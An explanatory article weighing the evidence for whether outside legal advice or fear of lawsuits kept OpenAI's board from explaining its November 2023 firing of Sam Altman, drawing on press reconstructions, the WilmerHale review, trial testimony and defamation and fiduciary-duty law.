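# Did legal advice or fear of lawsuits keep OpenAI's board silent about firing Sam Altman in 2023?

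## What the board said about the firing, and what it left out

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors gave one short reason in public and then would not elaborate, even to the company's executives. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's outside lawyer advised the directors to limit what they said publicly. There is much weaker evidence that they stayed silent because they feared lawsuits.

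OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft became its largest investor, eventually committing $13 billion. The nonprofit's board, rather than the investors, controlled the company and was formally responsible for advancing the mission. The independent directors owned no equity in OpenAI.

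Departures earlier in 2023 had shrunk that board from nine members to six, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction that the Hawaiian paper reprinted. Two of the six were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The remaining four voted to remove Altman:

- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders
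- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank

They voted on 16 November, in a video call of about 15 minutes, and told Altman around noon the next day.

### The public statement

In the announcement it posted that day, OpenAI (2023) explained the firing in two sentences totaling 45 words. After "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. It therefore no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. The rest of the announcement covers the appointment of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and OpenAI's structure and mission.

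A reader of those two sentences could not tell what Altman had said or failed to say, when, or on what subject. They contain no incident and no example, and they refer to no document or witness. Nor does the announcement explain what the review had consisted of or who had carried it out. Brockman lost the chairmanship in the same announcement, "as a part of this transition", with no reason at all. (He was supposed to stay on as president, but quit within hours.)

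The board's statement was unusually harsh. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) pointed out that companies normally send off a departing executive with faint praise, a euphemism or silence. OpenAI's directors thanked Altman for his contributions but also said publicly that they did not trust him. Axios reported that many observers assumed something bigger was behind it. A board that only wanted to avoid trouble could have written something blander. These directors made a serious accusation, which leaves the question of why they withheld the details.

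The directors had a second chance to explain the firing, so haste on the first day does not account for the lack of detail. On the night of Sunday 19 November they sent the staff a memo, which all four signed. The Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), another reprinted New York Times article, quotes from it. The memo was firmer than the public statement. It blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" for undermining the board's ability to supervise the company, and called his removal the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. It still cited no specific incident, although the directors had by then spent two days under pressure to give one.

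### Five days of asking

The Deccan Herald article says Microsoft learned of the firing one minute before the announcement. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Murati, who had no answers. He then called D'Angelo and asked what Altman could have done to make the board act so abruptly, and whether there was anything nefarious. D'Angelo replied "No" and otherwise spoke in generalities, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

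Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left in 2018, had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*, he told the jury that the board "never gave me a specific answer" whenever he asked why it had fired Altman. He agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for firing a chief executive. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* adds that Nadella thought "jealousies" might have played some part, which suggests that he still didn't know the reason two and a half years later.

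Nadella was hardly a neutral witness. Microsoft was a defendant, and in November 2023 he had backed Altman and offered him a job. But his testimony fits what the New York Times had reported within weeks of the firing, long before the trial. (The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) recorded. The case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not bear on why the board fired Altman or why it said so little.)

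OpenAI's own people got no fuller an explanation from the board than Nadella did. About 15 executives held a call with the board on the afternoon of the firing. The directors said that Altman had lied to them and that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. The next morning Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo, which Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* printed in full. He stated "definitively" that the board had not acted in response to malfeasance or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He attributed the firing to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

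This explanation came from management, not the board. Lightcap wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that he and his colleagues had since spoken with the board several times to understand its reasons. The memo is therefore a second-hand account by executives who were still trying to find out what had happened, and who had told the directors the night before to resign. Its phrase "breakdown in communication" is also kinder to Altman than the directors' "not consistently candid", which puts the fault on him alone. Lightcap was probably right that no financial or safety scandal lay behind the firing. D'Angelo had told Nadella much the same, and the later investigation supported this.

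Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, perhaps had the best claim to an answer. The directors named him interim chief executive on the evening of 19 November, after Murati declined to continue. In a post on X early the next morning, he wrote that Altman's removal had been handled "very badly" and promised to appoint an "independent investigator", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Interim CEO to Probe ‘Badly Handled’ Altman Exit* (2023). Bloomberg then reported, citing unnamed sources, that Shear himself had been "left in the dark". According to the Bloomberg passage quoted in Dexerto's *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI*, he had told people close to the company that he did not plan to stay if the board could not clearly explain its reasoning to him.

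It is hard to say how much Shear knew about why the board fired Altman. In his statement of 20 November, covered in CryptoSlate's *Interim OpenAI CEO Emmett Shear announces investigation as staff revolts against board*, he also denied that the board had removed Altman over a disagreement about safety, so someone had probably told him something about the reasons. The directors may have given him the same general account they gave everyone else, and he wanted the evidence. He held the job for 55 hours and 32 minutes, by the count in Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO*, and left saying he was pleased with the outcome.

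OpenAI reached a deal late on 21 November for Altman to return as chief executive without a seat on the board. By then, more than 700 of its 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

### The review period, and after

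The silence continued after the deal, but circumstances changed enough that it makes sense to divide it into three periods. During the five days, 17 to 21 November, the directors who had fired Altman were still in charge and trying to keep the decision from being reversed. During the review period, from late November 2023 to March 2024, an outside investigation of the firing was pending or under way. The third period began after March 2024, when the investigation was over.

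An explanation for the silence can fit one of these periods but not another. Nobody had yet agreed to an investigation on 17 November, so it cannot be why D'Angelo told Nadella so little that day. A lawyer's advice about what to announce on the day of a firing may do little to explain why Toner and McCauley still held back months after leaving the board. The board's membership also changed. Of its three directors after the deal, only D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman.

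By early December, the new board was also pressing for silence. Altman and some of his advisers wanted his name cleared. When one of them, the investor Ron Conway, pressed him about it, Altman replied in a text quoted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that he was working with the board: "They really want silence but i think important to address soon". The public reason for the silence had changed too. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported on 8 December that the board would not elaborate because of the ongoing independent investigation. A week after Altman's return, people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the lack of detail had left employees uneasy, and that some had looked for work at rival AI companies even once it was clear that he was coming back.

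The investigation had been a bargaining point. On 19 November, Altman and the directors were still arguing over whether a law firm should review his leadership. According to the New York Times account, the choice of Summers as a director persuaded Altman to accept an independent inquiry. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who investigated the episode for The New Yorker, said in the 2026 interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded the review as a condition of leaving, which is compatible with the Times account. If Farrow is right, the directors who would not explain themselves in November did want somebody to examine their reasons, which makes it more likely that they had a case to present.

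A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December, 17 days after the deal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board and its advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released the result on 8 March 2024. The most widely quoted phrase, which appeared in Fortune (2024) and many other places, was that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

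The summary that OpenAI published also says that the old board acted within its "broad discretion" in firing Altman. Together, the two findings mean that the directors were free to dismiss him or keep him, but they don't settle whether he had been candid. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust, and found that it had not come from worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast the company was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. Taylor, by then the board's chair, said more about Brockman than the original announcement had. He told reporters that trust had broken down with Brockman as well as with Altman, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

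WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This finding is less famous but more relevant to the board's silence, because it counts against the theory that the directors were hiding a different and bigger reason for the firing. It does not show that the reason they gave was a good one, or that the statement was complete. It is also in some tension with the firm's finding that the board acted on a shortened timetable and "without a full inquiry", since the statement had described a "deliberative review process". The summary of the firm's review does not reconcile the two.

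The summary also doesn't explain why the directors refused to give details. WilmerHale interviewed the old board's advisers, so it may well have learned what the lawyers had told the directors, but OpenAI never published a full report. According to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, no written report existed. WilmerHale delivered its findings in oral briefings, and the public got only a press release of about 800 words. Farrow contrasted this with the firm's investigations of the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which ran to hundreds of published pages, and said that many legal experts he had spoken to found the absence of a written report extraordinary. The end of the review removed the only reason for silence that the board had been giving in public since December, and in May 2024 Toner began to describe specific incidents under her own name.

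## The view that lawyers told the board to say little

The evidence that lawyers shaped the board's silence comes mainly from the New York Times reconstruction of 9 December 2023, by Tripp Mickle, Cade Metz, Mike Isaac and Karen Weise. In the text carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the reporters wrote that OpenAI's outside lawyer advised the directors to limit what they said publicly about the removal. They separately reported that, on a call with the executives, the directors cited legal reasons for refusing to elaborate. The Times did not report that a lawyer forbade the directors to tell the executives anything.

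### The advice about public statements

The Times did not name the outside lawyer, meaning one from an independent firm rather than the company's own staff. It called the lawyer OpenAI's, so the client was presumably the company and not the four directors personally. The lawyer advised the directors on what to tell the public. "Limit" is a fairly mild word, and the reporters did not write that the lawyer ruled out giving examples, or that the lawyer drafted or approved the two sentences OpenAI published. They mentioned the advice straight after the vote of 16 November, which suggests that the directors had it before the announcement, but they gave no date for it.

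The article draws on interviews with more than 25 people. For many contested details, the reporters said how many people had told them, but they gave no source for the lawyer's advice. The claim could have come from a director, or from someone who only heard about the advice later. By December the directors had faced three weeks of criticism, and a report that they had followed their lawyer's advice was useful to their side. Still, the Times stated the claim as fact, which reporters don't usually do with a claim they doubt.

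Sutskever, one of the four directors who fired Altman, came closest to confirming this view under oath. At the Musk trial in May 2026, he criticized his former colleagues for rushing the process, for their inexperience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. But WIRED did not report what the advice was about. It may have concerned what to announce, or something else, such as how much warning to give Altman or Microsoft.

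Sutskever also had reasons to spread the blame. He had voted for the firing and publicly regretted it three days later, and by the time of the trial he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reported that experts thought poor governance was more likely than bad legal advice to have caused the whole episode.

### The executives' call

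The "legal reasons" answer was published well before December. Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin (2023) described the call in the Wall Street Journal article *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI* while talks over Altman's return were continuing. They had interviewed more than a dozen OpenAI insiders and people around the company.

By their account, the talking points the board gave the executives on the day of the firing were no more informative than the public statement. At 2 p.m., Murati and Sutskever led an all-staff meeting. When an employee asked whether the staff would ever find out what Altman had done, Sutskever replied, "No." Afterwards, one of the executives told Sutskever that the lack of detail was unacceptable and demanded that the other directors join a video call.

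On that call the executives pressed for about 40 minutes for specific examples of Altman's lack of candor. The directors refused, citing legal reasons. During the call, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused them of violating their fiduciary duty. Some executives argued that the truth would come out anyway, because regulators and law enforcement, including the US attorney's office in Manhattan, were already asking them about the alleged lack of candor. The directors agreed to talk to their counsel, but when they came back a few hours later they were still unwilling to give specifics.

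In some ways this supports the lawyer theory better than the Times's sentence does. The directors cited the law on the day itself, before anyone had time to make up an excuse for how badly things had gone. They then consulted a lawyer about the executives' demand, and their answer stayed the same. Much of the account also seems to come from the executives' side, which had no reason to make the board look well advised. But the Journal did not report what counsel told the directors, or whether "their counsel" was OpenAI's outside lawyer or someone acting for them personally.

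When the directors came back, according to people familiar with the executives, they said Altman had been so deft that they couldn't even give a specific example. That explanation implies they had no examples, whereas a legal obstacle would mean they had examples they couldn't share.

The directors did have evidence to point to. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, described a 52-page memo in which Sutskever set out his concerns to the board, using screenshots and other records from Murati. Perhaps the directors said something like no single incident explained the decision, and the executives took this to mean there was nothing to tell. A person familiar with the board's thinking did tell Axios on 21 November that no single incident had led to the firing.

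Newspapers reported in November 2023 that the directors had cited legal reasons to the executives, and that they had consulted counsel and still refused. The outside lawyer's advice about public statements became known only in December.

Altman's text to Ron Conway, "They really want silence", also comes from the December article. He wrote it the week the article appeared, more than two weeks after the deal for his return, so "they" were the directors of the new board. The text is therefore not evidence of what any lawyer told the old board in November, and the new board had its own reason for silence, the pending investigation. If anything, the text suggests that the directors who fired Altman were not the only ones who wanted silence, since the new directors Taylor and Summers had no part in the firing to defend.

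### Why a lawyer might give this advice

The published accounts do not include the lawyer's reasoning, but ordinary legal practice suggests at least three possible reasons for keeping a client quiet, apart from the risk that Altman would sue for defamation.

The first is that a party's own words can generally be used against it in American courts. Suppose the directors had told the executives on 17 November that they fired Altman over two incidents, and a director later testified that a third had mattered more. An opposing lawyer would present the change as proof that the first two were pretexts. About 15 people were on the executives' side of the call, and any of them could have become a witness. The executives treated the inquiries from Manhattan as a reason to speak, but many lawyers would see them as a reason to say less.

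The second reason is attorney-client privilege, the rule that a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer can't be disclosed without the client's consent. A client who reveals the advice to outsiders can lose that protection, sometimes for related exchanges too. But the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, only what the client and the lawyer said to each other.

According to the Times, people with knowledge of the conversations said Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called this "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that Altman remembered the conversations differently. The directors could have described that dispute to the executives without risking attorney-client privilege, as long as they didn't add what their lawyer thought of it. Leaving out legal advice through 40 minutes of hostile questions is difficult, so a cautious lawyer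 might prefer that a client not start, but privilege alone is a poor reason for refusing to give any examples.

The third reason, confidentiality in personnel matters, fits this case better. Employers often decline to tell staff why a colleague left, partly to protect the people who complained. Field reported that Toner testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. The blogger Zvi, citing a later Wall Street Journal article in *OpenAI #12*, wrote that the directors felt they couldn't disclose how much of their information came from Murati. A detailed answer on the executives' call could have revealed her as a source to colleagues who were furious about the firing. A lawyer might well have counted that risk among the "legal reasons", although a board can want to protect a source without a lawyer's advice. Zvi pointed out that this does not explain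 why the directors couldn't talk about it with Murati herself.

### How much the advice explains

Even if a lawyer advised the four directors to say little, the decision was theirs. They controlled OpenAI on 17 November and could have given the executives two or three examples despite the advice. Their public statement was not cautious either. It accused Altman of a lack of candor, so if the advice was to say little, they followed it only after making that accusation.

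The bigger problem is that advice about public statements does not obviously cover a private call with the company's own executives, or D'Angelo's conversation with Nadella. It covers Altman even less, and Hagey and colleagues reported that the directors gave him no explanation when they fired him. The advice could still partly explain the directors' caution if anything they told 15 angry executives would have been public by evening. That is realistic, since details of the call reached the Journal within days. This reasoning applies less well to Shear, whom the directors had picked themselves.

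The directors did explain themselves to at least one person. In text messages on the night of 19 to 20 November, which became exhibits at the trial, Murati told Altman that the board had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Any legal obstacle therefore did not prevent every private explanation. But Murati was a special case, because the directors had made her interim chief executive two days earlier and had less to hide from her, since she had supplied much of the material.

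However, she later said in her deposition that the board "wasn't transparent with regard to firing Sam", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She may have meant how the board treated everyone else, or how it acted before that weekend conversation. Either way, her text is better evidence of what the directors told her, because she wrote it at the time.

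Somebody close to the board was also talking to reporters. On 21 November Axios described the board's "radio silence", but the same article gave the reasons for the firing from a person familiar with the board's thinking. If that person was a director, the rule only barred directors from being quoted by name, but the source may have been an adviser. Either way, the briefing was general and included no incident that Altman could rebut, which is roughly what one would expect from people trying to follow a lawyer's advice while losing a public argument.

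"Legal reasons" may also have been the easiest answer to give on a call that was going badly, because it ends a line of questioning without anyone having to admit that they disagree about the answer or haven't prepared one. There is some evidence of another motive. BNN Bloomberg reported that the board worried an apology over one incident would make it sound like the sole reason for the firing, when the directors believed the problems went deeper. A director could have that concern without ever speaking to a lawyer. This doesn't show that the legal reasons were invented, but we can't tell from the phrase alone how much they influenced the board's silence.

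### Whose lawyer it was

A company's lawyer owes loyalty to the company, even when advising its directors. This hardly mattered at noon on 17 November, because the directors spoke for OpenAI, but by that evening the company's executives were demanding that the board resign. Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, according to Fortune's (2023) report on her Wall Street Journal interview.

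A lawyer considering only OpenAI's interests could reasonably have advised the board to say almost nothing. OpenAI was close to a fundraising that would have valued it at nearly $90 billion, and each new detail about its chief executive's honesty could have harmed the company. But the directors had about a weekend to persuade employees and Microsoft that they had good grounds for firing Altman, and advice that was sound for the company could have ruined their chances. It is not known whether the directors had their own lawyer to point this out.

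The law was also unsettled. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) doubted that OpenAI's directors could put the interests of "all of humanity" first to the exclusion of investors and employees. A lawyer with similar doubts would not have wanted the directors to improvise about the mission. The best argument for that caution is probably what happened when Toner improvised on the executives' call. She replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, and within three days a version of that remark was in the employees' open letter against the board.

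The evidence may also be thin partly because the lawyer was OpenAI's. Under US law, the privilege in legal advice to a company generally belongs to the company, and control of it passes to the people who run the company next. After Toner and McCauley left the board, they could not decide on their own to publish what OpenAI's lawyer had told them. When Toner spoke at length on the TED podcast in May 2024, the host, not Toner, said she had been advised to keep quiet.

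### Whether silence cost the board its legitimacy

Criticism of the strategy began almost at once. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argued that the board's silence had made Altman the hero of the story. Lightcap and Shear had nearly exonerated him by denying that anything worse lay behind the firing, and the board offered nothing to counter their denials.

Commenters on internet forums blamed the lawyers more directly. They guessed that the directors had not foreseen the revolt and then did whatever counsel told them. That was speculation, but they also made a good argument that a quiet departure usually works because both sides have agreed to it. The chief executive leaves with thanks and a polite excuse, and neither side contradicts the other. This board had fired a popular chief executive without warning, so it had no such agreement, and Altman was free to campaign, which he did.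 The directors had also been discussing him privately for months, according to the Times, so they had time to have a lawyer clear a fuller statement in advance.

The best defense of the short statement is that a fuller explanation might not have saved the board and could have backfired. Much of the board's material was second-hand, passed from Murati to Sutskever and from him to the other directors. If the board had published a list of incidents and got one wrong, Altman's supporters would have focused on the error. The short statement at least held up in the WilmerHale review.

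Toner testified that Murati had been unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. The directors explained their reasons to her, yet, as Field noted, she then became the first person to sign the employees' letter. Murati already knew many of the facts, and she feared that the company was about to fall apart. More detail would not have removed that fear, for her or for several hundred employees with a job offer from Microsoft.

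The board's silence toward Shear is harder to defend, since he too was asking for a clear explanation. Showing him the evidence in confidence would have carried far less legal risk than publishing it, and the board needed his support more than almost anyone's.

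## The view that the board feared being sued

A director can follow a lawyer's advice to say little without fearing a lawsuit. The lawyer may want to protect a source or the company, and the director may go along because they hired the lawyer for advice. The outside lawyer's advice is therefore not evidence that the four directors feared being sued. Better evidence would be a director, or someone who had talked to one, saying that they did.

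No director or lawyer involved said publicly during the five days or the review period that fear of a lawsuit was keeping the board quiet. The New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg did not make that claim either in their reconstructions of the firing. But the directors faced legal threats, and one report from that weekend comes fairly close to the claim.

### The threats and what they demanded

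The earliest was Kwon's accusation on the executives' call of 17 November. "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die," he told the directors, according to two people quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Toner replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." Kwon had been OpenAI's general counsel, so the directors had some reason to take him seriously on fiduciary duty, a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation.

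Toner's answer would have come close to admitting a breach at an ordinary company, but it was defensible at OpenAI. The company's charter, which Fortune (2023) quoted that week, reads "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and a nonprofit with that purpose could in principle decide that its business was doing more harm than good. Toner's answer was still a terrible thing to say to 15 angry people. In the employees' open letter, as lawyers at Foley & Lardner quoted it in LegalTech News, her "could" had become "would". Any director who was worried about lawsuits had just seen how a remark can change when other people repeat it.

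Forbes reported over the weekend of 18 and 19 November that investors were considering a lawsuit, according to *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). On Monday 20 November, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (Tong, Hu and Godoy, 2023) that some investors were studying their options with legal advisers and feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars if OpenAI collapsed.

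Two sources told Mathews much the same that day. Most of the venture firms had bought their shares that April, in a $300 million deal that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. The firing had put the next share sale in doubt, and Microsoft's offer to hire Altman could have left the firms with nothing. Mathews wrote that it was unclear what they would have alleged in court.

The most direct threat became public only on 7 December, when Toner gave an interview to the Wall Street Journal. She said that an OpenAI lawyer had tried to tell the directors it would be "illegal for us not to resign immediately" (Al-Sibai, *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman*). The lawyer argued that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart. Toner called this an "intimidation tactic" (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Robison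 placed the episode during the staff revolt, so it probably happened between 18 and 21 November. Neither article named the lawyer, who may or may not have been the one who had advised the board on its public statements.

None of these threats can have started the silence. OpenAI published its two sentences before the executives' call, and the directors were refusing to give details that same afternoon, before anyone reported that investors might sue. According to the Times, Kwon accused the directors after they had told the executives that they couldn't elaborate. His accusation may have made them more reluctant to explain, since they consulted counsel afterwards and still gave no more detail. They could also have expected a suit before anyone threatened one, as many boards would on firing a famous chief executive, but the later threats aren't evidence that they did.

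The threats also gave the directors more reason to explain the firing than to stay silent. Kwon and the other executives wanted the directors to explain themselves and then resign, the investors wanted Altman back, and the lawyer wanted resignations. Nobody was threatening to sue the directors for talking, and a board accused of wrecking a company for no reason would normally defend itself by explaining why it acted.

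Sixteen days after the deal for Altman's return, Toner accused an OpenAI lawyer of intimidation, under her own name in a national newspaper, but still declined to describe what Altman had done. This also suggests that she was not mainly afraid of OpenAI's lawyers, because someone who was would probably have kept quiet about both.

### A report of "legal liability concerns"

On Sunday 19 November, McKay, founder of the AI news site Maginative, wrote in *OpenAI Negotiations Stall Over Legal Liability Concerns Amid Push to Reinstate Altman* that Altman wanted the board to issue a statement absolving him of wrongdoing. According to unnamed sources, the directors were resisting because of "potential legal liability concerns".

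McKay's report is the closest thing to a contemporary report that the directors feared a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence. He credited Bloomberg for the news of Altman's demands, and it's unclear whether the sources for the liability claim were his own. The Bloomberg story reposted as Webjosh's *Talks To Get Back Sam Altman As OpenAI CEO Hit Roadblock* attributed the impasse to the makeup and role of the board. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions*, published on 8 December 2023, again mentioned that the directors had refused to absolve Altman, but gave no legal reason.

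Even if McKay was right, refusing to clear Altman is different from refusing to explain why the board fired him. A statement that he had done nothing wrong would have contradicted the board's public statement two days earlier. Altman could have used it as evidence that the original accusation was false, and investors could have used it as evidence that the directors had fired him without grounds. A director could be afraid to sign such a statement and still be willing to give examples of what Altman had done.

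### How speaking could have led to a lawsuit

The law can show whether a fear of being sued would have been reasonable. It can't show that the directors had one.

Altman's most obvious claim would have been for defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A true statement isn't defamatory in American law. A public figure also has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court set this standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and soon extended it to public figures. Altman, who had met President Biden and toured 21 cities in 2023, would almost certainly have counted as one.

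This standard protects honest mistakes. If the directors sincerely believed the screenshots that Murati supplied, Altman would have struggled to win even if some of them were misleading. OpenAI's published summary of the WilmerHale review would have helped the directors, since its finding about their public statement suggests that they meant what they wrote.

The best argument for caution is that specific accusations are easier to disprove than general ones. A court would struggle to test whether someone was "consistently candid", but whether Altman told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board is a matter of fact that somebody would have to prove. People who repeat a false accusation can generally be liable along with whoever made it first, and much of the material was second-hand. Even a weak suit is expensive and unpleasant to defend, and Bloomberg described the board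 as unpaid, so the outside directors would have taken that risk for no salary.

However, being vague doesn't always reduce the risk of a defamation suit. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a statement framed as opinion can still be defamatory if it implies false facts. When an accusation of dishonesty has no details, readers may imagine them, and many people assumed that Altman had done something much worse than the directors had in mind. Setting out the true facts and then giving an opinion about them is often safer.

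California law also gives some protection to statements made without malice to others who share a legitimate interest in the subject. Executives asking why the board had fired their boss would probably qualify. The directors therefore had more legal protection on the call with executives than in the public statement.

The directors used some of that room. They told the executives that Altman had lied to the board, a blunter charge than anything in the announcement, but declined to say what he had lied about. It was odd to use the word "lied" if they feared a defamation suit.

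Altman would also have had trouble suing over the incident with McCauley because, according to Bloomberg, he offered during the talks about his return to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some board members' views while lobbying for a director's removal. The offer isn't conclusive, since courts often exclude offers made in settlement talks, and OpenAI disputed the directors' account. But the directors knew about the offer, so they should have been less worried about being sued over this example than over most others.

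**Employment.** A claim for wrongful dismissal looks weaker still. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal, such as discrimination. Unless Altman's contract gave him more protection, the board didn't need to prove misconduct. A lawyer might see this as a reason to offer no explanation, since an explanation gives the other side something to attack, but the board had already offered one. Altman also owned only a tiny stake in OpenAI, according to the Times reconstruction, so he had less money at stake than most founders would.

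Investors had the most to lose but perhaps the weakest legal case. Venture capitalists usually have board seats or votes in the companies they back, but a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor," Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Tong and colleagues. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska thought that operating through a limited liability company might further protect the nonprofit's directors. He said that investors who found a way to sue would have a "weak case", because the law gives boards broad latitude to make business decisions, even bad ones, and allows them to fire visionary founders.

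Weitzel's point also undercuts what the OpenAI lawyer told Toner. If the law allows directors to make decisions that backfire, the company's collapse would not by itself have meant that they had breached their duties.

The directors could still face legal claims, though. In their LegalTech News article, the Foley & Lardner lawyers explained that Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, holds nonprofit directors to largely the same standards as directors of ordinary companies. They owe a duty of loyalty, to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own, and a duty of care, to inform themselves properly before they decide. The lawyers saw little sign that the directors had acted for personal gain. They had more doubts about care, because the board had fired Altman unexpectedly, excluded Brockman from its deliberations, given Microsoft only a few minutes' notice and apparently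 disregarded the pending share sale.

They also thought that the board had worded its public statement "meticulously" to emphasize the duty of care, and had included the phrase "deliberative review process" to show that the directors had reviewed the matter carefully. If so, somebody was thinking about liability before the announcement went out. This is about the best indirect evidence that the board feared being sued, but it is a guess by lawyers who weren't involved. They also wrote that it was unclear whether the board had consulted anyone before the firing, although the Times had reported the outside lawyer's advice in December.

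A worry about the duty of care would mostly explain why the directors stayed silent about their own process, since they had held a 15-minute vote without a full inquiry. It would have given them less reason to withhold examples of Altman's conduct, because those would have helped to show that they were well informed.

### Where the libel theory came from

The idea that the board kept quiet for fear of a defamation suit in particular seems to have circulated mainly on internet forums. Soon after the firing, one commenter called the announcement borderline defamatory, but was complaining that the board had behaved unprofessionally, not explaining why it had said so little.

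The theory appears in a comment written after WilmerHale's review. The commenter wondered why the board had never simply said that Altman gave false information to get a director removed, and tentatively suggested that the risk of libel might have been too great. Alternatively, the commenter guessed, whoever Altman had lied to didn't want to corroborate it. The commenter did not claim any inside knowledge.

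The Times and Bloomberg had already printed the allegation in December 2023, with OpenAI's response, so it was evidently possible to publish it. This doesn't prove that a director could safely have made the allegation in November, because newspapers have their own libel lawyers and their sources stayed anonymous.

### After Altman's return

The investors' threat depended on Altman's absence, so it no longer applied after 21 November and cannot explain why Toner and McCauley said so little during the review period. They may have had other legal worries by then. *The Sound of Silence* (2024), a law article about directors who resign, treats breach of fiduciary duty and damage to personal reputation as possible limits on what departing directors say. A former director generally still has to keep the company's confidences, and the investigators were about to interview members of the old board.

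Neither Altman nor the investors are publicly known to have sued the four directors over the firing. In early 2024 the Foley & Lardner lawyers wrote that the firing had so far "only been judged in the court of public opinion". Musk's suit did reach trial, but it was against Altman, Brockman and the two companies, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility.

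## What Toner and other insiders said later, and the reasons that were not legal

Toner gave her first detailed public account of the firing on 28 May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). WilmerHale had finished its review by then, and she was willing to describe specific things that Altman had done:

- The board learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter.
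- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
- He repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had.
- After Toner co-wrote a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

She said there were other examples she couldn't share, and that she could share the last one because the press had already reported it widely. She also said that in October 2023 two executives told the directors about their own experiences with Altman, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots. She did not name the executives, and said they had since tried to play down what they told the board.

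The episode contains much less about why the board wouldn't explain itself. The host, Bilawal Sidhu, said in his introduction that Toner couldn't say much at the time because an investigation was under way and she "was advised to keep mum". He did not say who had advised her, or whether it was a lawyer. He was talking about the review period, after she had resigned, not about the executives' call.

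Toner explained why the directors kept the plan secret before the firing. They expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine them if he had any inkling of it, so they told "essentially almost no one in advance", apart from "our legal team". As a director speaking under her own name, she confirmed that lawyers knew about the plan before 17 November. But she didn't say what the lawyers advised or whom they represented, and this reason for secrecy no longer applied once the directors had told Altman he was fired.

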